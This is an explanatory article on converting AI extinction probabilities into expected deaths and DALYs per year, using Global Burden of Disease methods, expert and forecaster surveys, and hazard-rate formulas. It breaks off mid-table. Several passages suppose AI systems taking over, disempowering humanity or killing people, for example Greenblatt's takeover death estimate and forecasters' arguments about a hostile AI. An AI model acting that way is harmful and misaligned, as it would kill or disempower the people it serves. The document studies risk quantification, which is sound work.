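# Converting extinction probabilities into annual expected deaths and DALYs

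## What is being converted, and into what

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often state the worst of them as a probability over a period, for example "a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction this century". Health agencies compare malaria, road crashes and depression by the deaths and disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) each causes in a year, where one DALY is one lost year of healthy life. Converting an extinction probability into expected deaths and DALYs per year lets someone deciding how to divide money or attention compare it with the figures for diseases.

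A single reference case illustrates the method. It assumes a 10% probability of extinction, meaning the death of all humans, over 100 years at a constant rate, in a population of 8.3 billion. The 10% is a round number that keeps the arithmetic easy to follow, not an estimate of the risk.

### Why the conversion needs an average

The usual source for comparisons between diseases is the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Its researchers adopted the DALY because counting deaths misses much of the harm ill health does to people. For the 2023 edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) reports more DALYs from low back pain than from lung cancer, although all of low back pain's burden comes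 from time lived in pain rather than early death.

GBD is a record of harm that has already happened. Its charts show a bump in injury burden for 1994, largely from the Rwandan genocide, and a bigger bump in communicable disease for 2021 and 2022, from COVID-19. GBD counts a catastrophe only in the years when people died of it. A disaster that could have struck in 2023 but didn't adds nothing to the 2023 figures, whether its probability was one in a million or one in three.

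A record of annual deaths by cause would show zero deaths from AI extinction for every year so far, and about 8.3 billion in a single year if it happened. Neither figure is useful for comparing the risk with tuberculosis. Multiplying the 8.3 billion deaths by the probability of extinction over a given period, then dividing by the number of years in that period, gives expected deaths per year, which can be compared with annual tuberculosis deaths.

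### Expected deaths

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that a dam stands above a town of 10,000 people, and that engineers see a 1% chance each year of a collapse that drowns them all. Expected deaths are 1% of 10,000, or 100 a year. If the engineers also see a 5% chance of a smaller flood that would kill 200, that adds another 10, and the total comes to 110. In general:

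expected deaths = (probability of outcome 1 × deaths in outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × deaths in outcome 2) + …

The reference case includes only the extinction term of this sum. It leaves out AI disasters that would kill a million or a billion people, so the result understates the expected harm from AI even if the 10% is exactly right.

With a thousand such dams, about ten would collapse in a typical year, killing close to 100,000 people, as the average predicts. There is only one human species, so there is no large set of cases over which deaths from extinction could approach their average.

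### YLL, YLD and DALYs

Years of life lost (YLL) measure early death by counting, for each death, the years that a person of that age could still have expected to live. GBD's researchers take this number from a standard life table built on the lowest death rates found in any country. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* reproduces some of the table's values: 74 years remain at age 15, and 25.7 at age 65. Age 40 is halfway between, so one death at 40 counts as roughly 50 YLL.

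These values also show why years of life lost cannot be calculated by subtracting the age at death from a fixed lifespan. A 15-year-old with 74 years left can expect to reach 89, while a 65-year-old with 25.7 years left can expect to reach almost 91, because they have already survived the risks of dying younger. Subtracting the age at death from life expectancy at birth ignores this, and the guide *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* describes the resulting estimates as biased.

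Years lived with disability (YLD) measure ill health. Every condition has a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death). A person who lives for ten years with a condition of weight 0.2 loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 YLD. The 2010 edition of GBD gave blindness a weight of 0.195. When a person has two conditions, GBD researchers multiply the shares of health that remain, so weights of 0.2 and 0.3 combine to 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44, rather than adding the weights to get 0.5.

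The weights come from surveys. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* describes web surveys in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden that asked people which of two hypothetical individuals in different states of health was healthier. The researchers pooled the answers with those from an earlier study and used a statistical model to place 183 health states on the scale from 0 to 1. IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2021 (GBD 2021) Disability Weights* covers 440 health states.

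DALYs are the sum of YLL and YLD. Someone who falls ill at 30 with the condition of weight 0.2 and dies of it at 40 loses 2 + 50 = 52 DALYs. The illness adds 0.2 YLD in each of the ten years, and the death adds all 50 YLL in the year it happens.

Adding them together also sets an exchange rate between death and illness, so one death at 40 counts as much as 250 years of life with the condition of weight 0.2. This rate barely affects an extinction burden, which consists almost wholly of YLL, but it does affect the burdens of the diseases being compared with extinction. If survey respondents had judged back pain or depression less severe, those conditions would have smaller DALY totals, and a given extinction probability would rank higher against them.

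### The Global Burden of Disease study

GBD 2023 covers 204 countries and territories for every year from 1990 to 2023, and draws on more than 310,000 data sources. With each edition the researchers re-estimate the whole series, so the new figures replace all the older ones. The total for deaths comes from the GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators (2025), in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, and the other world totals from the Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators:

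| Measure, world, 2023 | Estimate | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 60.0 million | 59.0 to 61.2 million |
| YLL | 1.81 billion | 1.78 to 1.84 billion |
| YLD | 0.99 billion | 0.76 to 1.28 billion |
| DALYs | 2.80 billion | 2.57 to 3.08 billion |

Dividing YLL by deaths gives about 30 years lost per death. The number of deaths is known to within about 2%, but the amount of ill health is known much less precisely, so nearly all the uncertainty in the DALY total comes from YLD.

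To rank causes of death, the researchers need to assign each death to exactly one cause. They follow the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's (WHO) coding system, and use the underlying cause. This is the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death or, for accidents and violence, the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. If a man breaks his hip in a road crash, develops sepsis in hospital and dies, the underlying cause is the crash.

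Death certificates often break this rule. *Public health utility of cause of death data* (Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) describes how GBD's researchers handle "garbage codes", which are entries that are too vague, name a late stage of the process such as sepsis or heart failure, or cannot be a cause of death at all, such as senility. In 2015 the vaguest kinds made up 3.7% to 67.3% of registered deaths, depending on where the data came from. The researchers group deaths with garbage codes and reassign them to the most probable underlying causes, partly by using records that list several conditions for one death. They then multiply each cause's share by a separate estimate of all deaths in that place, age group and sex.

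A death can also be split among several causes. *Quantifying years of life lost in Australia* compares YLL under this method with YLL under the single-cause rule. The single-cause rule has the advantage that the causes add up to the total and no death is counted twice.

An extinction caused by AI does not fit this scheme neatly. If an AI system helped somebody release an engineered virus, the underlying cause under the rule would be the infection, and deaths in a war fought with autonomous weapons would fall under GBD's heading for conflict and terrorism. AI would then be closer to what GBD calls a risk factor, such as smoking or high blood pressure, which acts through several diseases at once. But for each of its 88 risk factors, GBD estimates how much of the burden would have been absent if people's exposure had been at the safest level, which is different from a probability of future harm.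 In 2023 that came to 1.27 billion DALYs for all of them together. An extinction that has not happened has caused no burden to divide up, so the AI row in any ranking is added to the 60 million deaths rather than being a share of them.

Like GBD, WHO publishes estimates of DALYs, YLL and YLD by cause. The latest year in its *Global Health Estimates 2021* (2024) is 2021, when COVID-19 was at or near the top of the list of causes. By 2023, according to the Causes of Death Collaborators, COVID-19 had dropped to 20th among causes of death. That makes 2023 the better year for comparing a risk with ordinary disease.

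### The calculation in one line

The whole conversion is a chain of six quantities:

probability → yearly rate → population → deaths → years lost → rank

Run crudely, the reference case takes two operations to reach deaths. Dividing 10% by 100 years gives 0.1% a year, and 0.1% of 8.3 billion is 8.3 million expected deaths a year. That is about one death for every seven that GBD counts from all causes together. Every step on the way involves a choice that the arithmetic hides:

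1. The probability depends on who gives it and on what event they have in mind. Some estimates are for existential catastrophe, which includes permanent and drastic losses of humanity's prospects that people survive. A number of that kind does not translate into deaths without a further assumption about how many people die.
2. Dividing by 100 treats every year of the century alike. Someone who thinks that the danger lies mostly in the next twenty years should have a much higher rate now and a lower one later.
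3. The 8.3 billion are the people alive today. An extinction in the 2090s would kill a different number of people, many of whom are not born yet.
4. Multiplying the rate by the whole population assumes that everybody dies, as the word extinction requires. A lesser catastrophe needs another factor, the fraction killed. The crude sum also includes people who would have died of something else in the same year, but they are under 1% of the total.
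5. The years lost depend on the ages of the dead. The average age at death in 2023 was 63.4 years, by the estimate of the Causes of Death Collaborators. Extinction would take people at whatever age they had reached, children included, so the average victim would be younger and would lose more than the 30 years of the average death today.
6. A rank depends on how finely the list divides diseases. GBD sorts causes into a hierarchy of four levels, with three broad groups at the top and 22 clusters below them. Heart attacks and strokes fall in one cluster, cardiovascular diseases, at the second level, and the third level separates them. The same 8.3 million deaths can come out lower on a list of clusters than on a list of single diseases.

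### An average that no year will match

The figure of 8.3 million expected deaths per year is an average of two possible outcomes, neither of which is close to it. In the reference case, each year has a 99.9% chance of no deaths from this cause and a 0.1% chance of 8.3 billion. Over the century, the crude method gives 830 million expected deaths, from a 10% chance of 8.3 billion deaths and a 90% chance of none.

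A common disease behaves differently because it kills people more or less independently. Suppose each of 8.3 billion people had an independent 0.1% risk of dying of some illness this year. Expected deaths would again be 8.3 million, and the actual number would almost certainly be within about 6,000 of that. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the average, would be about 2,900 deaths, compared with about 260 million in the all-or-nothing case.

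Both cases raise an individual's risk of dying this year by the same amount, 0.1 percentage points. For the average person in the world, the risk from all other causes is roughly 0.7%.

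## Choosing the probability: which event, by when, according to whom

A real estimate to replace the reference case's 10% has to come from a survey, a forecasting tournament or a named person. Published estimates differ in the event they describe, the date they run to and who gave them.

### The published estimates

The strictest definition comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, extinction meant that AI wipes out humanity or cuts the world population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years because of AI. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. They worked in teams, wrote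 down their reasons and revised their forecasts as they went.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers about a broader event, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. The organisers assigned three versions of the main question at random, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists. One gives no date and no cause beyond future AI advances, one adds "within the next 100 years", and one specifies human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the distribution of the 1,321 answers to the undated general version.

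AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers sent 19,874 invitations, 10% of recipients replied, and removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's forecasts from the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026 for an AI-caused catastrophe, meaning that over a tenth of those living when a five-year period begins have died by the time it finishes. Panel members answered separately for a world where AI progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI as a capable assistant, and one where it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

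Some of the highest estimates come from people who work on the problem. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years was "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%.

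| Source of the estimate | Event | By when | Sample | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRI tournament 2022, superforecasters | AI causes extinction or cuts the population below 5,000 | 2100 | 88 | 0.38% | – |
| FRI tournament 2022, AI experts | the same | 2100 | 29 | 3% | – |
| FRI tournament 2022, superforecasters | AI catastrophe: more than 10% of humans die within five years | 2100 | 88 | 2.13% | – |
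| FRI tournament 2022, AI experts | the same | 2100 | 30 | 12% | – |
| AI Impacts 2023 | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | the same | no date | 1,489 over three wordings | 10% | 18.3% |
| FRI's LEAP panel 2026, experts, slow progress | AI catastrophe: more than 10% of people alive die within five years | 2100 | – | 2% | – |
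| FRI's LEAP panel 2026, experts, rapid progress | the same | 2100 | – | 10% | – |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" | before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | a decade | 1 | 10% | – |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI causes extinction | next decade | 1 | above 10% | – |

FRI mainly reports medians, so its rows have no mean. The 2024 mean of 18.3% is for the undated general question. The mean for all three wordings combined was 18.2%.

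Three rows of the table contain a 10% probability, each for a different event and time frame. AI researchers gave 10% for extinction or disempowerment at any time. The LEAP experts gave it for the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, assuming rapid progress. Hinton's 10% was for the death of everyone within ten years.

### By when, and on what condition

Calculating an annual figure requires a time period, and the most quoted AI Impacts question doesn't specify one. A 10% chance that something happens eventually can't be spread over years, because it could happen next year or in the year 3000. The version of the question with a 100-year limit fits the conversion better. In 2023 the median answer to both versions was 5%, so the time limit made no difference to the typical answer.

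The period of a dated estimate matters as much as its percentage. "By 2100" gave the tournament's forecasters 78 years and the LEAP panel 74. Hinton's figure and the reference case both use a 10% probability, but his covers ten years instead of a hundred, so it produces roughly ten times as many expected deaths per year. Reporters sometimes change the period without saying so. Hubinger said "within the next decade", but the summary above the Los Angeles Times article reads "this decade", which leaves a little over four years.

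Some other public estimates have no date. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, sees at least a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. According to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. The same note includes a dated estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

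Williams's number is conditional, so converting it requires first multiplying it by the chance that the condition holds and adding the risk from the remaining cases. The LEAP figures are also conditional. Someone who thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely, and ignores everything between them, would get 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6% for a catastrophe by 2100.

The condition attached to a probability can matter more than the choice of forecaster. After the 2022 tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Low and high estimates therefore differ partly because forecasters disagree about when powerful AI will exist. Hubinger's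 figure also depends on future systems. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes him as calling the risk from present models low.

### Which figures count deaths

Multiplying an extinction probability by the world population of 8.3 billion gives expected deaths. The tournament's definition of extinction allows up to 5,000 survivors, too few to noticeably change the result. The experts' 3% gives 249 million expected deaths by 2100, and the superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 32 million.

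Multiplying a probability of "extinction or disempowerment" by the whole population gives an upper limit on expected deaths, because it assumes that everyone dies in every future in which humanity loses control. The size of the overestimate is unknown, because AI Impacts did not ask respondents to split their probability between extinction and disempowerment. AI Impacts broadened the question on purpose, to cover outcomes that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. It also acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the answers, since some respondents named other risks in their written comments. One of the 59 safety leaders put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

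Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that if AI systems took over, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, with a 25% chance of literal extinction. That implies that about a third of people die, on average, in the takeovers that humanity survives (25% × 100% + 75% × 33% ≈ 50%). Applying his 50% to the 2024 median of 10% would cut expected deaths from 830 million to 415 million. His estimate is one person's judgement, but anyone using the AI Impacts numbers has to supply a value for this factor.

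Figures for existential catastrophe need the same correction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 10% risk from AI over the century to 2120, the same probability and period as in the reference case. But his estimate covers "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which includes a permanent dictatorship that kills few people. Using his 10% in the reference case would count every such outcome as 8.3 billion deaths.

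Some thresholds for catastrophe can be met by either deaths or financial losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts in a Delphi study (a survey in repeated rounds) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. "Catastrophic" means something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A cyberattack that caused $200 billion in losses and killed nobody would qualify, so the experts' estimates are consistent with zero deaths. The 18 probabilities also can't simply be added up, because one disaster might count under several of the risks.

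The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar threshold for smaller events, asking experts how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%. Multiplying 62% by 50 would give neither the expected number of deaths nor a lower limit on it, because a qualifying event could kill more than 50 people or meet the threshold through damage alone.

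Polls that describe risk in words give no probability to multiply. Kommersant's *Politico* summarises a September 2026 poll of 2,100 American adults, conducted for Politico, in which 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. One respondent may use "moderate" to mean 2% and another to mean 40%.

### When only part of the population dies

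A catastrophe in the FRI sense kills more than a tenth of humanity, but the threshold sets only a minimum. The calculation needs the average toll over all the catastrophes that would qualify:

expected deaths = probability × expected fraction killed × population

For the LEAP question, the expected fraction killed lies somewhere between 0.1 and 1. With 8.3 billion people and the 10% that experts gave for rapid progress, the limits are:

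- 0.10 × 0.1 × 8.3 billion = 83 million expected deaths, if every catastrophe only just passes the threshold
- 0.10 × 1 × 8.3 billion = 830 million, if every catastrophe is an extinction

The same calculation for slow progress, at 2%, gives 17 million to 166 million expected deaths. Even the lower limit is slightly too high if the question is read literally, because some of those people would have died without a catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year, which is roughly 3.5% of the people alive at the start of any five-year period by the time it ends.

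Historical data can help narrow the range. Deaths in wars and epidemics roughly follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in size cuts the frequency by about the same factor. Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, fitted such a law to battle deaths in wars between states from 1823 to 2003. In his fit, the chance that a war kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x* to the power −0.53. Multiplying *x* by ten therefore cuts that chance to about 30% of its previous value, because 10 to the power −0.53 is 0.295.

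Suppose that the fraction of humanity killed by a catastrophe follows this law between a tenth and everyone. Writing *a* for the exponent 0.53, the average is:

expected fraction killed = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × [1 − 0.1^(1 − a)] ÷ [0.1^(−a) − 1] = 1.128 × 0.661 ÷ 2.388 = 0.31

So a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity kills just under a third on average, and the LEAP figure for rapid progress becomes about 260 million expected deaths. The exact exponent hardly matters, since any value of *a* from 0.3 to 0.8 gives an average between 28% and 34%.

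The result does depend on how the top of the scale is handled. A power law has no upper limit, so this one assigns some probability to events that would kill more people than exist. The calculation above discards those events and spreads their probability over the rest, which leaves almost none for exact extinction. The alternative is to count each of them as an extinction. Then 30% of all catastrophes past the 10% threshold kill everybody, the expected fraction rises to 52%, and expected deaths rise to about 430 million. The record of past wars provides no basis for choosing between the two treatments.

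Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast both events. The experts' medians were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, so extinction made up a quarter of their probability of catastrophe. If the other three quarters killed only the minimum of 10%, the average toll would be 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 10% = 32.5%. The same calculation gives 26% for the superforecasters, whose medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. A third is therefore close to the lowest average toll consistent with the experts' answers. If the non-extinction cases follow the power law, the average toll rises to 48% for the experts and 43% for the superforecasters. These figures are rough because they combine medians from two questions, and the median person on one may not be the median person on the other.

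There are good reasons to doubt that the historical law applies to AI. The Second World War, the deadliest war in Clauset's data, killed less than 1% of the world's population in battle, so applying the formula to extinction means extrapolating beyond every event it was fitted to. The record also cannot include an extinction, because no one would survive to compile it.

Wars tend to end when one side gives up, and epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect. An AI system that wanted people out of the way would face neither limit, and might go on until nobody could resist it. It might also stop early. Some tournament forecasters argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them. Others thought that AI systems might use up resources that people need to survive, or make the Earth uninhabitable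 as a side effect. These arguments suggest that the toll would be either modest or total, with intermediate tolls less likely than under a power law. In the LEAP panel, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before any catastrophe reached 10%. That would lower the probability of passing the threshold, but we can infer little from it about the toll beyond that point.

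### Mean or median

A survey produces hundreds of different probabilities, but the conversion uses only one. Reporters usually quote the median, the middle answer. The mean is the more natural choice for an expected value.

Suppose nine forecasters say 1% and a tenth says 50%. The median is 1%. Someone who can't tell which forecaster is right might give each a one-in-ten chance of being right. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, which is the mean. For 8.3 billion people, the mean gives 490 million expected deaths, while the median gives 83 million. The median would be 1% whether the tenth forecaster said 2% or 99%, so it leaves out the answers that contribute most to the expected loss.

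In the AI Impacts data the choice changes the result by a factor of two or three:

| Survey | Deaths from the median | Deaths from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 415 million | 1.34 billion |
| December 2024 | 830 million | 1.52 billion |

Both columns count disempowerment as death, so they are upper limits in that respect.

The argument against the mean is that a few extreme answers can have a large effect on it. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%, so the top 5% of respondents all answered 70% or more and account for at least 3.5 of the mean's 16.2 percentage points. In a small group, one person can have a similar effect. If one of the tournament's 29 AI experts had moved from 3% to 90%, the group's mean for extinction would have risen by three percentage points, an increase equal to the group's median. The same change among 1,321 respondents would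 add less than a tenth of a point.

Careless answers and protest votes also raise the mean more than they lower it, because a person who believes the risk is 0.1% and misreads the question can answer 50 points too high but at most 0.1 points too low. This probably explains only a little of the gap between mean and median. According to Portfolio, 26% of respondents in December 2024 gave a probability of 25% or more, which is far too many to dismiss as mistakes.

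Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds as a compromise. It turns each of the n forecasters' probabilities into odds (1% becomes 1 to 99), multiplies the odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. In the example with ten forecasters it gives 1.6%, close to the median. It fails if anyone answers 0% or 100%, and some AI researchers gave each of those answers. It is also the wrong average for someone who gives each forecaster an equal chance of being correct.

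For estimating expected deaths, the mean is the better default in a large sample, with the median reported alongside it to show how much the high answers raise it. Only medians are available here for FRI, and in groups where most answers are near zero and a few are much higher, the mean would almost certainly be higher than the median. Comparing an FRI median with an AI Impacts mean would therefore exaggerate the difference between the groups.

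### Whose answers

Any method of averaging forecasts still requires choosing whose forecasts to include. The tournament's experts gave extinction by 2100 about eight times the probability that the superforecasters did, after months in which each group could read the other's arguments.

To find out who was more reliable, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other participants will forecast, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it. The five best-scoring experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction, against 3% for all experts. Hadshar notes that high scorers may be good forecasters, in which case their low numbers deserve more weight. But the superforecasters gained their advantage by predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. It is unknown whether reciprocal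 scoring identifies people who are right about the distant future, and five experts is a very small sample.

Surveys of AI researchers may have the opposite bias, because people alarmed by the risk may be more likely to respond. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median in 2023 was also 5%. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. This is decent evidence against a large bias, although 85% of the people invited did not respond, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

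Selection bias is much stronger among the 59 safety leaders, most of whom work on the problem because they already think it serious. It is strongest among people who speak to reporters. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of the large AI laboratories, including Irving and Nanda, and that the organisers acknowledge the group is not representative. Someone who put the risk at 0.01% would have had little reason to take part.

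Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, which also gave about 10% (median 10.0%, mean 10.2%), with a spread one fifth as wide as that of the AI researchers. This agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence, because the models' training data probably include the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Treating their answers as 241 further opinions would count the same human estimates twice.

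### How wording moves the answers

Small changes to a question can matter more than the choice of respondents. In the most extreme case, from FRI's work on the 2022 tournament, researchers gave one group of survey respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X" instead of a percentage. AI Impacts reports that the resulting extinction probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Dividing by a million would reduce the 415 million expected deaths implied by a 5% answer to 415.

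AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that not every answer of 5% stands for a much smaller probability. A person whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would type 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they also meant a tiny figure. People who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who have not. The organisers know of only one case in which researchers have seen the effect. These points are reasonable for AI researchers, who use probabilities at work, but weaker for the general public, because percentages may encourage people to pick a small round number for anything they consider unlikely but possible.

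The answer format can also set a floor on the recorded probability. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a March 2026 Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Respondents chose from seven ranges, the lowest of them "under 5%", and each answer was counted as the midpoint of its range. Someone who thought extinction had a one-in-a-million chance was therefore recorded at 2.5%, which would mean more than 200 million expected deaths. The survey also told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which the original AI Impacts question does not. The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the talk and in the 60–80% range after it. Most of the difference from the AI researchers' 5% probably comes from who chose to attend, but the added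 assumption would also push answers up.

Even careful respondents can give inconsistent answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer was 10% for the question about human inability to control AI, but 5% for the general question, which covers that cause and every other. One person could not coherently give both answers, because an outcome cannot be more probable from one cause than from all causes combined. Different respondents answered each version, but they were randomly assigned, so a real difference of opinion between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects of this kind among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

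Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* goes further, arguing that the way AI Impacts frames the question inflates the danger. The gap between 5% and 10% supports the claim that framing matters, but it cannot show which wording comes closer to the truth, or whether both are too high. Converting the 10% figure gives twice as many expected deaths as converting the 5% figure, even though both come from the same year's survey.

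## From a probability by a date to a yearly rate

Most extinction forecasts give a cumulative probability, the chance that extinction happens before a stated date, while disease statistics count deaths in a single year. Two formulas convert a cumulative probability into a yearly one. The first gives the average over the whole period, and the second gives the risk in a particular year if humanity survives to the start of it.

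### Two formulas

Let P be the cumulative probability and T the number of years it covers. The average yearly probability is

P ÷ T

Extinction can happen only once, so the chances that it happens in each year from year 1 through year T add up to exactly P. Dividing P by T gives the average chance per year, whether the risk is steady or concentrated almost entirely in one decade. In the reference case, this is 10% ÷ 100 years = 0.1% a year.

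*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) quotes a comparison that Sandman, a risk communication specialist, wrote in 1987. One hazard kills 50 people a year across a country. Another has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. Both have the same expected deaths per year, since 10% × 5,000 ÷ 10 = 50.

The average doesn't give the risk in any particular year. People alive in 2090 would know that no extinction had happened so far, and would want to know the chance of one in their own year, which is the annual hazard. If the hazard has the same value h throughout, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. That chance must equal 1 − P, so

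h = −ln(1 − P) ÷ T

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the reference case, −ln(0.9) ÷ 100 = 0.105% a year.

Because h is a continuous rate, the chance of extinction within one year is 1 − e^(−h). This is almost equal to h when h is small, but not for the most extreme forecasts. For Williams's conditional 70% within three years, the average is 23% a year and h is 40%, but the chance of extinction in each year, if humanity survives to the start of it, is 33%.

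| Cumulative probability | Period | P ÷ T | −ln(1 − P) ÷ T | Deaths a year from P ÷ T | Deaths a year from the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.0100% | 0.0101% | 0.83 million | 0.83 million |
| 10% | 100 years | 0.100% | 0.105% | 8.3 million | 8.7 million |
| 20% | 100 years | 0.200% | 0.223% | 16.6 million | 18.5 million |
| 50% | 100 years | 0.500% | 0.693% | 41.5 million | 57.5 million |
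| 10% | 10 years | 1.00% | 1.05% | 83.0 million | 87.4 million |

For small probabilities, the hazard exceeds the average by a proportion of about P ÷ 2, which is 0.5% at P = 1% and about 5% at P = 10%. At P = 50%, the gap is 39%. As P approaches 100%, the hazard rises without limit, while the average over a century cannot exceed 1% a year.

The two figures differ because the average includes years that humanity may not reach. In the reference case, expected deaths as seen from today fall from 8.7 million in the first year to 7.9 million in the hundredth, because by then there is nearly a 10% chance that extinction has already happened. The average over all hundred years is 8.3 million. If the risk is constant, the hazard is the better figure to compare with this year's deaths from malaria. The average is better for describing the whole century and needs no assumption about timing.

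Multiplying a yearly rate by the number of years to get a cumulative probability causes larger errors. At 1% a year for 100 years, the probability of extinction is 1 − 0.99^100 = 63%, not 100%.

### The horizon matters more than the formula

The choice between the formulas changes the reference case by 5%. Shortening the period to ten years, as in Hinton's estimate, raises expected deaths from 8.7 million to 87 million a year, more than the 60 million deaths from all causes in 2023.

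A 10% chance of extinction within ten years does not determine the risk after that. If the same hazard continued for a century, the probability of extinction would be 1 − 0.9^10 = 65%. If the danger ended after the first decade, the century's probability would stay at 10%. The average would then be 0.1% a year, as in the reference case, but the risk would be 1% a year for the first ten years and zero for the other ninety. Quoting only the century's average would hide the fact that today's risk is ten times higher.

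### When the rate changes over time

Forecasters who give probabilities for several dates reveal when they expect the danger to come. Between two dates t₁ and t₂, with cumulative probabilities P₁ and P₂, the hazard is

h = [ln(1 − P₁) − ln(1 − P₂)] ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

Hadshar reports that the AI experts in the 2022 persuasion tournament gave median probabilities of extinction caused by AI of 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. The hazard between 2030 and 2050 is therefore [ln(0.9998) − ln(0.989)] ÷ 20 = 0.054% a year. The table shows hazards calculated the same way from the tournament's other forecasts and from those the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its LEAP panel in 2026. The first period starts in 2022 for the tournament and in 2026 for LEAP.

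| Forecast | Up to 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 | Constant rate to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, tournament experts | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% | 0.039% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% | 0.0049% |
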